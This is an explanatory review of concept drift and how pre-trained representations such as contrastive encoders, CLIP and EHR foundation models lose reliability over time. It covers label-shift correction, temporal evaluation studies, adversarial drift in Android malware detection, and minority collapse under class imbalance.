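# Concept drift and the reliability of pre-trained representations

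## What are concept drift and pre-trained representations, and where do they meet?

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a machine-learning model handles. The inputs, their labels, or the relation between the two may change. A pre-trained representation is the list of numbers that a neural network produces for an input after training on a large, general collection of images or text. One group typically trains the network, and others build classifiers, search tools and detectors on top of its output. This arrangement depends on later inputs resembling the training collection, but they often differ from it because new products replace old ones, cameras improve, slang changes, and an illness that was common one winter is rare the next.

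Much of the research on drift deals with data streams, which arrive in sequence and cannot be stored in full or shuffled beforehand. Its vocabulary can also be applied to pre-training, though with some difficulty, because different authors use the same words differently.

### What changes when data drift

Let X stand for an input, Y for its label, and Pₜ(X, Y) for the joint distribution at time t, that is, how often each pairing of input and label occurs. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, define drift as any change in that distribution from one moment to the next:

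Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, Y)

The definition is broad, and most of the finer terms come from splitting the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y) is the share of each class. P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given an input, which is what a classifier tries to estimate. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

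In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Rain and snow change the pictures but not what counts as a car. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The usual example is an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In the remaining case, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same input should now get a different label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, mentions job titles, fashion and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as categories whose definitions change with usage.

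A change in P(Y|X) can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. In the chapter's extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the photographs stay the same, so someone with only unlabelled photographs cannot tell that anything has changed. Any drift detector that inspects inputs without labels has the same limit.

Drift also differs in timing. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates sudden drift with the jump in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one slowly takes over, as when the tastes of a service's users change with fashion. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back, as holiday shopping does every December. A model that discarded last December's data has to learn that pattern again. Surveys usually add incremental drift, such as a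 slow change in climate, which passes through intermediate states that belong to neither the old pattern nor the new.

Lu and colleagues use "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) alone, because such a change leaves the correct boundary between classes where it was. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, trace several competing definitions and settle on their own: the data move into unfamiliar regions, possibly with new labels, but every earlier input keeps its old classification. A model can still need updating under this definition, and they distinguish two situations. In "zoom-in" drift, the data concentrate in a region that the earlier data covered only thinly, so a rough approximation of the boundary that was good enough before now reduces accuracy. In "expansionary" drift, the data enter a region with no earlier examples.

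### Why a change in class frequency is enough to change P(Y|X)

The two ways of splitting the joint distribution are easy to confuse, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that a clinic handles two illnesses, A and B, and that x is a rash. Of the patients with A, 60% have the rash, so P(x|A) = 0.6. Of those with B, 30% have it, so P(x|B) = 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patient with a rash has A:

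P(A|x) = P(x|A) P(A) / [P(x|A) P(A) + P(x|B) P(B)]

If the two illnesses are equally common, the probability that a patient with the rash has A is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67. If A's share then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability drops to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or 0.18. A rule that diagnoses A from the rash is now wrong more than four times in five, even though neither the illnesses nor how often each causes the rash has changed.

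P(x) has also changed, since 45% of patients had a rash at first and 33% have one now. So a pure label shift, which changes only P(y) in the second split, changes both P(x) and P(y|x) in the first.

This kind of drift is fairly easy to correct in a finished classifier, without retraining. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) uses a correction that follows from Bayes' rule. It multiplies each old probability by the ratio of the new class share to the old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the clinic, 0.67 × (0.1/0.5) is 0.13 and 0.33 × (0.9/0.5) is 0.60, and 0.13 out of 0.73 is 0.18 again. The method assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Modern neural networks often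 aren't calibrated, so the paper includes a calibration step.

It also needs the new class shares, but new data usually arrive without labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the shares from the classifier's own outputs. In the rash example, a crude classifier could predict A whenever the rash is present. It would predict A for 60% of true A cases and 30% of true B cases. If 33% of the new patients have a rash, the new share q of illness A must satisfy 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.33, so q = 0.1. The method works even if the classifier is biased, provided that it predicts A at different rates for the two classes; if both rates were 0.3, the equation would have no unique solution. The method also assumes that P(X|Y) has stayed the same and that no third illness has appeared.

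The literature on pre-training does not always follow this arithmetic. *Adapting Multi-Modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift from Pre-training Onwards* (Yang, Lu and Yu, 2025), an ICLR paper on models that combine images and text, discusses "tailed" drift, in which a few head classes come to have many examples and a long tail of others have few. It defines this drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and reserves a change in P(Y|X) for the arrival of unknown categories. That definition would be wrong in the clinic. It is right in the special case where the input fully determines the label, because covariate shift and label shift can then hold at the same time, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out. For example, if no patient with B ever had the rash, P(A|x) would be 1 whatever the share of A.

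Classes barely overlap in sharp photographs of cats and lorries, but they do overlap in blurred or cropped pictures and between look-alike species. A classifier built on a pre-trained network also receives only the network's output, not the photograph. If the network gives two classes nearly the same output, they overlap for the classifier, and class frequency again affects which label is more probable. The assumption is therefore a reasonable simplification for clean image collections but a poor one for the representation. The paper's measurements of image-text alignment do not depend on it.

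Barboza and colleagues object that defining drift by the joint distribution hides the cause of a change, which is another reason not to read too much into a shift in P(Y|X). In their medical example, severely ill patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the proportion of severely ill patients changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. Two drifts that look alike in the statistics can therefore require different responses.

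### Encoders, embeddings and how to test them

Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, on a broad collection of data and usually without human labels. It produces an encoder f, a network that turns an input x into a vector f(x), often of several hundred numbers or more. This vector is the input's embedding, or representation, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. Inputs that are alike in ways that matter should have vectors that are close together. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard next step, in which developers use whatever labelled examples are available to either fine-tune the encoder or train a lightweight prediction head on top of it.

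The choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning matters for measuring drift. A linear probe uses the simplest head, a linear classifier, and the experimenter trains only that classifier while the encoder stays frozen. The classifier computes a score wₖ · f(x) + bₖ for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Since the encoder cannot adjust, the probe's accuracy indicates what the embeddings already contain in an easily usable form. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder's weights on the new task, which can repair some of what pre-training did badly. A method that looks good after fine-tuning may therefore look worse under a linear probe.

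Contrastive learning is among the most common ways to train an encoder without labels. The training program takes an item, say a photograph of a heron, and makes two altered views of it by cropping or recolouring. It adjusts the encoder so that the embeddings of these two views move together while those of other items move away. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, goes by the name InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* introduced it in 2018, and in the notation of Erol and colleagues the loss for a single item is

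L = −log [ exp(s(u, v₀)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(u, vᵢ)/τ) ],  with i running from 0 to K

Here u is the embedding of the first view of an item (the anchor), v₀ is the embedding of the second view of the same item (the positive), and v₁ to v_K are the embeddings of K other items (the negatives). The function s is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Training averages L over many anchors.

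The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the correct match among K + 1 candidates. With τ = 0.1, a positive at similarity 0.9 and a single negative at 0.5, that probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If the negative's similarity rises to 0.8, the probability drops to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31. Negatives that resemble the anchor therefore contribute most of the loss, and which negatives appear depends on the data.

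Drift affects contrastive pre-training with or without labels. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) shows that the score which minimises the loss is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the probability of the candidate x given the anchor c, divided by how common x is overall. If a certain kind of image accompanies an anchor with probability 0.02 and makes up 0.001 of the data, its ratio is 20. If that kind of image becomes four times as common overall but its probability given the anchor stays at 0.02, the ratio falls to 5. The ideal similarity between two items therefore depends on how common things are in the training data as well as on the items themselves.

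Several contrastive methods also use a second network, called a momentum teacher, to supply the training targets. Its weights are a running average of the trained network's weights.

### The places where drift reaches a representation

Drift can occur inside the pre-training data, while the encoder is still learning. In *Resilient Contrastive Pre-training under Non-Stationary Drift*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) define pre-training on a stream as training in which the data distribution can change from one iteration to the next. They name medical imaging networks and fleets of self-driving cars as sources of such data. Cossu and colleagues distinguish natural streams, such as sensor readings that arrive in real time, from artificial streams, where a program reads a dataset in chunks because it is too large to load at once. If the files are sorted by year or by website, the reading order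 produces drift even when the world has not changed.

Shuffling the whole archive removes this kind of drift, since every batch then mixes all years, but it doesn't fix imbalance, because a class with few pictures still has few. This distinction matters because experimenters often use a fixed, unbalanced dataset to stand in for drift, as Yang and colleagues do with ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Unless the experimenter also arranges such a dataset in a changing order, its distribution is the same at every step, so it contains no drift by the formal definition. Results on it are direct evidence about rare classes, but evidence about change over time only by analogy.

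Drift can also occur after pre-training, between the end of data collection and the encoder's use. The encoder stays fixed while its inputs change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of an advertising model whose owners forget to update it when the iPad comes on the market. How serious this is depends on what changed. If a company redefines which messages count as spam, the embeddings of those messages may still contain everything needed, and training a new head on fresh labels will be enough. But if the new inputs differ in a way the encoder never learned to register, it may give two of them the same embedding, and any head will then give them the same output. New labels therefore help with a changed P(Y|X) only to the extent that the encoder preserved the relevant differences.

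The remedy for an outdated encoder is a newer one, but replacing the encoder also causes drift. The new encoder produces different vectors for the same photographs, even though their labels haven't changed. InfoNCE constrains only the angles between embeddings, so two training runs can produce the same angles with entirely different coordinates. For a classifier trained on the old vectors, both the distribution of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels have changed.

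### What it means for a representation to be reliable

Accuracy on a test set from the same period as the training data is a poor guide to reliability under drift. *Is Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning More Robust than Supervised Learning?*, which compares the two kinds of training under corrupted and shifted data, argues that earlier work focused on recognition accuracy and neglected robustness to distribution shift, which matters just as much for reliability. Under drift, a reliable representation has to satisfy four requirements, and it can satisfy some while failing others.

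A reliable pre-trained representation should support accurate predictions on data collected after the pre-training data. The natural way to measure this is to train a head on embeddings from one period and test it on embeddings from a later period.

Accuracy on rare classes needs to be reported separately because it has little effect on the overall average. If a class makes up 1% of the test inputs and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points, which most people would attribute to noise. Yang and colleagues follow a common convention and report accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training examples, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20.

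The embeddings should also separate out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of kinds absent from the training data, from familiar ones. A classifier trained only on herons and storks will label a drone as one or the other. A simple distance threshold can flag the drone for human review if its embedding is far from all the training embeddings, but will miss the error if the embedding is among those of the herons.

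The final requirement is stability between versions. Classifiers and search indexes built on one encoder should keep working, or need only minor repairs, when a new version replaces it. This conflicts with the need for accuracy on new data, because frequent retraining keeps an encoder current but changes its vectors each time. Stability does not require a model to preserve everything it learned. Cossu and colleagues observe that forgetting can be desirable when a new concept contradicts an old one. For example, a model that still applies last decade's diagnostic criteria gives wrong answers if those criteria have changed.

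## How quickly does a representation trained on past data go out of date?

The rate varies with the data and the task. Web text has changed a little almost every year since 2013, and language models predict it less well the further its date is from their training year. Within two years of its last training data, one widely used image-text encoder lost about 8% on a search task but only about 1% on an average classification task. In hospital records, a single change in how staff code diagnoses hurt performance more than years of gradual drift.

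Measuring this kind of decline requires dated data, because a random train-test split mixes the years. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes one design, the temporal drift matrix. The experimenter divides the timeline into periods, trains one model on all data up to the end of each period i, and tests every model on every period j. Entry Mᵢⱼ is model i's score on period j, and entries with j > i measure performance on future data.

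A model's score may fall as the test data get newer because the model is out of date or because the newer data are harder for any model. Comparing an old model with a current one on the same test period distinguishes these explanations.

### How web text has changed since 2013

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured change in three text collections used to pre-train language models: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022). All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their makers filtered the pages differently, so a trend that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one team's filter.

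The median document has become longer and easier to compress, which means its wording is more repetitive or predictable. To track changes in grammar and subject matter, the researchers counted parts of speech and used a classifier to sort documents by topic. Both distributions moved further from their 2013 values almost every year.

To measure meaning, Thomas and colleagues passed documents from each year through a fixed encoder, Qwen3-4B-Embedding, and averaged each year's embeddings into a centroid. The distance from the 2013 centroid grew almost every year, and two other encoders gave the same result. For scale, they compared this drift with the distances between collections. The choice of year can matter about as much as the choice of collection, since the drift within one collection reached roughly the full distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half the distance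 between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline.

Part of this drift comes from the way Common Crawl gathers pages. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when the archive expanded its coverage and the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Text written by language models probably contributes too. A detector's estimate of the share of such text stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply in the two collections that extend past that date. But the long-term trends began years earlier, so machine-written text can at most have accelerated them.

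An encoder's performance can suffer when either the world or the crawler changes. The cause matters for predicting how quickly the next encoder will go out of date, because new subjects keep appearing, while an expansion of the crawl is a one-off event.

### What a gap of several years costs

A change in the data need not harm a model, so Thomas and colleagues also tested its effect. For each collection and each year, they trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested it on text from every year. The loss L(s, t) measures how badly a model trained on year s predicts text from year t. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

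ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.3 on 2022 text, and a model trained on 2022 text has a loss of 3.1. The excess loss of 0.2 reflects the mismatch in dates rather than the difficulty of the 2022 text.

In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened, with no age at which a model suddenly stopped working.

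For the same pair of years, a model trained on the earlier year also did worse on the later year's text than a model trained on the later year did on the earlier year's. The paper says this makes sense because time runs in one direction, but it doesn't test a cause. New vocabulary is a plausible one. Suppose a new word makes up one token in a thousand of later text and one in ten million of earlier text. For a model trained on the earlier text, the word adds about 0.008 per token to the loss on later text, because the model gives almost no probability to a word that appears often. For a model trained on the later text, it adds only about 0.001 per token on earlier text, because the model reserves just a little probability for a word that hardly occurs.

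A word that falls out of use has the opposite effect, so this explanation works only if new words appear faster than old ones disappear. That seems likely on the web, where old pages stay online and later crawls copy them again. For example, a crawl from 2022 contains plenty of text written in 2012.

These experiments are limited evidence about encoders because they measure next-token prediction rather than how well a linear probe works on the embeddings. The models are also small, and each was trained on one year of text, whereas developers normally pool many years. A further experiment, closer to normal practice, compared models trained on all FineWeb text up to a cutoff with models trained on only the last five years of that text. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on scientific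 papers from arXiv.

The paper also tested finished models on material from different dates. Scores did not always fall as the material got newer, so age is clearly not the only thing that affects them. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent material when identifying which paper a passage cites, but better when answering questions about news articles. Google's Gemma 3 models were better at telling true from fake image-and-title posts on Reddit when the posts were more recent, although every post predated the models' training cutoff.

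Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, recent scores predicted future ones better than old scores did. Predicting each year's score from the average of all past years' scores gave a mean error of 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only the previous year's score reduced the error to 0.020, and a forecasting model, Chronos-2, reduced it to 0.019.

Pooled scores can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. When models were tested on assigning papers to subject categories, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical average for all 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode performed best in 10 of them. A probe result from several years ago is a similarly weak reason to keep using an encoder.

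### An image-text encoder after its training data end

The best-known measurement for an image encoder is of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on data up to 2020. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained contrastively to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It can classify a picture without labelled training examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing the picture's embedding with those of the class names.

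Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, dated 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, covering 2014 to 2022, by the first crawl in which each pair appeared. For a sample of 10,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr, these dates followed the true upload dates reasonably well. In the main test, retrieval, a model had to match an image to its caption, or a caption to its image, among 4,000 pairs from the same period. The score is the share of cases in which the model ranks the correct match first.

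Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with newer ones from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection whose training data extend to 2022. On image-caption pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's models scored about 8% lower. The gap was much wider for captions that mention COVID-19. On pictures from Flickr, there was almost no gap, which suggests that the photographs people post there changed less than the rest of the web.

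The effect was much smaller for classification than for retrieval. The researchers built a dated test from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The drop averaged about 1% across all classes. For motor vehicles, the main text gives a drop of about 4%, but the appendix gives 7%. Classification was probably less affected because ImageNet's list of classes is fixed and consists largely of animals and everyday objects, while captions can mention anything.

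A model can do well on the standard ImageNet tests and still be out of date, because the tests contain no subjects that appeared after 2020. They include sketches, artistic renderings and other deliberate variations, and OpenAI's models were slightly more robust on them than the newer ones.

### Could something other than date explain the gap?

OpenAI's models and the newer OpenCLIP models were trained on collections that differ in size and filtering as well as date. However, OpenAI's models did worse on data from 2021–2022 than on data from 2014–2016, while the OpenCLIP models kept their performance. An advantage that stayed constant over time could not explain this difference.

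Several OpenCLIP models were trained on data from Common Crawl, which also supplied the test pairs. If the mix of sites in Common Crawl changes, as it did in 2017, models trained on it will do better on test pairs from its later years even if the world has stayed the same. The 8% difference therefore combines the effects of date and source, and the comparison cannot separate them.

Garg and colleagues did test for a simpler problem: the newer models' training data might include some of the test pairs. They removed the test pairs from DataComp, one of the OpenCLIP collections, trained new models on the remaining data, and saw the same trends.

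Many developers filter their data by having an existing CLIP model score how well each caption fits its picture and keeping the best pairs. This procedure kept more of the old data than of the new. Models trained on data filtered this way did 6% better on standard tests than models trained with basic filters, but over 5% worse on the dated retrieval test. An old CLIP model probably gives low scores to pairs about things it has never learned, so the filter removes them. An encoder trained on filtered data that extends to 2022 can still behave like an older one, so the cutoff date is an optimistic estimate of how current an encoder is.

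The researchers' own models allow a cleaner comparison because they all share one data source and one training recipe. At the largest scale, models trained on all data up to a given year scored on average about 12 points lower on later years than on that year. Some of this drop may be due to later years being harder in general rather than to the models' age. Even so, the drop makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between OpenAI's models and the newer ones to their data sources.

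### Three ways a frozen encoder fails

When a score drops, any of three things could have gone wrong inside the encoder, and they need different repairs. The drop alone doesn't show which one happened.

An encoder gives every input an embedding, even if the subject did not exist during training. A photo of a home COVID-19 test might be placed among pregnancy tests, and a caption that mentions the disease might be placed among general medical text. If the image and caption end up in unrelated places, zero-shot search returns the wrong matches. A linear classifier can still learn from labelled examples to separate the new items if they form a group slightly apart from the old ones, but not if they are scattered among them.

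A representation can go out of date when a detail the encoder discarded starts to matter. Contrastive training that creates views by recolouring pictures favours an encoder that ignores colour. If a plant disease later spreads whose only visible sign is yellow leaves, the encoder may give healthy and diseased leaves the same embedding. A classifier trained on new labels could not then separate them, so the developers would have to fine-tune or replace the encoder.

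The relationship between embeddings and labels can change over time. In the dated images that Garg and colleagues collected, the class "mask" shifted from masquerade masks to surgical and protective ones. Even if an encoder represents both kinds well and keeps them far apart, a classifier trained on the earlier pictures will miss most of the new ones, because its boundary surrounds only the masquerade masks. In that case, training a new classifier on recent labels is enough, as it is when the definition of spam changes.

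Training a new linear probe on recent labelled data can help tell these apart. If accuracy returns to its former level, either the relationship between embeddings and labels had changed, or a new concept had appeared whose embeddings were linearly separable from the others. If accuracy stays low even with plenty of labels, the problem is probably in the encoder. The TiC-CLIP comparison used only zero-shot scores, so it doesn't show how much of the 8% a new probe could have recovered.

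### What can theory guarantee?

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, ask how much worse a contrastive encoder can perform when its classes move in the feature space. They analyse a classifier that represents each class by the mean of its embeddings and scores an input for each class by the inner product of the input's embedding and the class mean. Let ε be the largest distance any class mean moves between pre-training and later use, R the maximum length of an embedding, and L the maximum rate at which the classification loss can change with the scores.

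The argument takes three steps. If each mean moves by at most ε, the difference between two means changes by at most 2ε. The inner product of that difference with an embedding of length R or less changes by at most 2Rε. The loss then changes by at most L times as much, which gives

loss after the shift ≤ (C − κ)/(1 − κ) + 2LRε

Here C is the contrastive loss, simplified to one negative per anchor, and κ is the probability that two items drawn at random belong to the same class. The formula omits a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The three steps above support adding 2LRε, and the paper's text describes it as a penalty. The paper's inequalities subtract it, however, which would mean that a larger shift improves the guarantee.

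The guarantee is useful only for small shifts. For embeddings of length 1 and the hinge loss, a common classification loss for which L is 1, the penalty is at most 0.2 if the means move by 0.1. If they move by 0.5, the penalty can reach 1, which is the loss of a classifier that gives every class the same score.

The proof also doesn't cover drift that changes how widely the new inputs scatter, because it averages the loss over inputs from the old classes and moves only the means. For example, embeddings might lie on a line, with the mean of class A at +1 and the mean of class B at −1. If half of the new A items land at +4 and half at −2, the mean of A is still +1 and ε is zero, but half of A's items are now closer to B's mean.

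For a class that did not exist during pre-training, Alvandi and Rezaei measure the distance from its mean to the nearest weighted average of the old class means. The penalty grows with that distance. This accounts for a new class that lies far from every such average, but a small distance doesn't show that the encoder can handle the class. For example, a new class whose mean falls exactly between those of herons and storks incurs no distance penalty, although it may be very hard to tell from either.

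Their experiments do show that the movement of class means is a useful indicator. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class means moved further from their original positions. They also tested PACS, which shows seven classes of objects as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives the accuracy of an encoder trained without labels, with the class means estimated from five labelled examples.

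| Style | Shift of class means | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.43 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| Paintings | 4.65 | 74.9% | 23.6% |
| Cartoons | 5.50 | 71.7% | 36.7% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 65.4% | 26.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the shift grows in the two-class experiment, but not in the seven-class one, where accuracy is highest on cartoons despite their having the second-largest shift. Neither experiment orders its data by time, so both offer only an analogy for how a representation goes out of date.

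### Evidence that pre-training slows the decline

Hospital records provide the best evidence that pre-training can also protect against drift. They are a demanding test because they change both slowly and abruptly. Models are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

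The abrupt changes can be severe. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested models on intensive-care records in chronological order. When the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, the AUROC of one model for predicting death fell by 0.29, more than half the 0.5 range between chance and perfect prediction. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a slight decline in performance over the years, then a steep one after October 2015, when diagnosis codes switched from the international standard ICD-9 to its successor, ICD-10. A model trained on the old codes had learned nothing about the new ones, even though the illnesses were the same.

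Tests that ignore dates hide such failures. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) found on several datasets that they overestimate how well a model will do in actual use. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) proposes a measure that shows the decline directly, the "aging effect". For a model trained Δ years before the test year t, it is the average over test years of

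(AUCₜ − AUCₜ₋Δ) / (AUCₜ − 0.5)

where AUCₜ is the score of a model trained in year t, and AUCₜ₋Δ is the score of the older model on the same test year. AUC is short for AUROC here. If the current model scores 0.85 and the older one 0.80, the older model has lost 0.05 of a possible 0.35, or 14% of the useful range. On the raw scale the drop looks much smaller.

Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested whether a model built on a pre-trained encoder loses accuracy more slowly over time than a conventional model. Using electronic health records (EHR) from Stanford's hospitals, they trained the encoder to predict the next day's codes from the codes for each patient's earlier diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to predict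 four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days, and transfer to intensive care. The conventional model was the same type of classifier, trained on a list of which codes appeared in the patient's record and when.

Both models were trained on records from 2009 to 2012 and tested on patients from 2013 to 2021. On the tasks where performance visibly declined, the average AUROC after five to nine years had fallen by 7% for the conventional model and by 3% for the model with a transformer encoder, the type of network used in language models. The transformer-based model was also usually more accurate from the start.

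This is close to an ideal test of a frozen representation, since the encoder and the classifier both stayed as they were in 2012. Both models were tested on the same patients, so harder cases in later years cannot explain the difference between them. The source of the advantage is less clear. The encoder could learn from the histories of many patients who were never admitted to a ward, which the conventional model did not use. Guo and colleagues also gave the encoder each code's broader categories, so that a rare code for earwax in both ears also counted as a disorder of the external ear. Broad categories are likely to be less affected than narrow ones when coding habits change, and a conventional model might benefit from them as well.

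The encoder also became more robust as the team increased the number of pre-training patients from 36,000 to 1.8 million. However, the larger sets included more recent years, up to 2019, which the researchers acknowledge may explain some of the improvement. The result also comes from a single hospital system and an encoder with at most 42 million parameters, trained to predict codes rather than by contrastive learning.

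Guo's results and the CLIP measurements are compatible. Guo's health study compares a pre-trained encoder with a simpler model of the same age, while the CLIP study compares an older pre-trained encoder with newer ones. Pre-training can slow the decline in performance, but an old encoder can still perform worse than a recent one.

### When opponents cause the drift

Malware differs from the cases so far because its writers are trying to evade detection. They can test a new program against a detector and keep changing it until it goes undetected, so the data move towards the regions where the detector is weakest. A detector's past rate of decline is therefore a poor guide to its future rate, because a more successful detector gives malware writers more reason to change their programs.

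*LAMDA* (2025) tracks this decline using more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. About 37% of the apps are malware. The dataset covers 1,380 malware families, which are groups of related programs, and 150,000 samples that belong to no larger group. Standard machine-learning detectors trained on earlier years became less accurate on later ones. This is hard to prevent because a detector that learns from families has no related programs to compare with the isolated samples.

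A natural defence is to examine each app in several ways, assuming that a disguise that hides one sign of malware will leave another visible. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested this idea on a large collection of Android apps labelled by date, each described by several types of features. Agreement between the types declined over time, so drift affected the relation between them as well as each type separately. A system that relies on their agreement will therefore become less dependable as it ages.

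Neither collection shows how much of the decline is due to deliberate evasion. Harmless apps also change as developers adopt new tools and Android is updated, and *LAMDA* counts changes in both harmless and malicious apps as drift.

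## What happens to the feature space when some classes become rare?

In label shift, a class can become rarer while its examples look the same. Training a classifier with labels on imbalanced data moves its vectors for the rare classes close together. Under extreme imbalance these vectors merge, and the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart. The effect is usually weaker in encoders trained without labels. One measurement on an image-text model suggests severe damage, but the imbalanced training set was also eleven times smaller than the balanced one, which may explain some of the damage.

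### Why frequent classes take up more room

Like a linear probe, the last layer of a classifier scores an image with embedding h by wₖ · h, using one vector wₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pₖ that add up to one. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Each training image therefore moves every class vector a little, in proportion to

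(1 − pₖ) h for the correct class, and −pₖ h for every other class

An image pulls the vector of its own class towards its embedding and pushes all the others away.

Suppose a dataset has seven frequent classes with 5,000 images each and three rare classes, A, B and C, with five images each. At the start of training, the classifier gives every class a probability of about 0.1. Over one pass through the data, the five images of A pull A's vector toward their embeddings with a total weight of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, while the 35,000 images of the frequent classes push it away from theirs with a total weight of 35,000 × 0.1 = 3,500. B's vector gets the same push, so the two vectors move almost in parallel. Their movements differ by only 5(h_A − h_B), where h_A and h_B are the average embeddings of the two classes. With 5,000 images in every class, the difference would be 5,000(h_A − h_B).

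The push weakens as the classifier learns to give rare classes a low probability on images of frequent ones. Long training could then separate A from B if the class vectors could grow without limit, but developers normally keep them short with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The 15 rare images are 0.04% of the dataset, so separating them barely lowers the average loss, while separating the frequent classes lowers it a lot. Training therefore uses most of the limited vector length to separate the frequent classes. The encoder learns from the same loss, so the frequent classes also have the most influence on the embeddings.

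### When rare classes merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, worked out where this process ends. A full network is too complicated to analyse, so they kept only the last layer and treated the embedding of each training image as a free variable. In place of weight decay, their model limits the average squared length of the embeddings and, separately, that of the class vectors.

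When all classes are the same size, the best solution is symmetrical. All embeddings of a class coincide, and the angle between any two class vectors has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, the widest possible if every pair of vectors is equally far apart.

The researchers then gave each frequent class R times as many images as each rare one. When they solved the model numerically, the angle between the vectors of rare classes shrank as R grew, and reached zero at a finite ratio. They call this minority collapse. Beyond that ratio, the classifier gives all the rare classes equal probabilities on any image.

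The theorem proves only that the difference between any two rare-class vectors in the best solution goes to zero as the ratio R goes to infinity. It assumes cross-entropy loss, only two class sizes, fixed numbers of frequent and rare classes, and embeddings with at least as many dimensions as there are classes. The paper finds numerically that these vectors merge at a finite ratio, but leaves the proof to future work.

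A real encoder cannot give every image the embedding that would minimize the loss, but the vectors also merged when Fang and colleagues trained two standard network types, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Merging sometimes required an extreme ratio. With seven frequent and three rare classes, the rare-class vectors of a ResNet-18 merged at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves one or two images in each rare class. By comparison, the largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1,280 images and the smallest has five, a ratio of 256. The threshold depends on the number of classes and the strength of weight decay, so these values can't be applied directly to ImageNet-LT. But even before they merge, rare classes are closer together than frequent ones.

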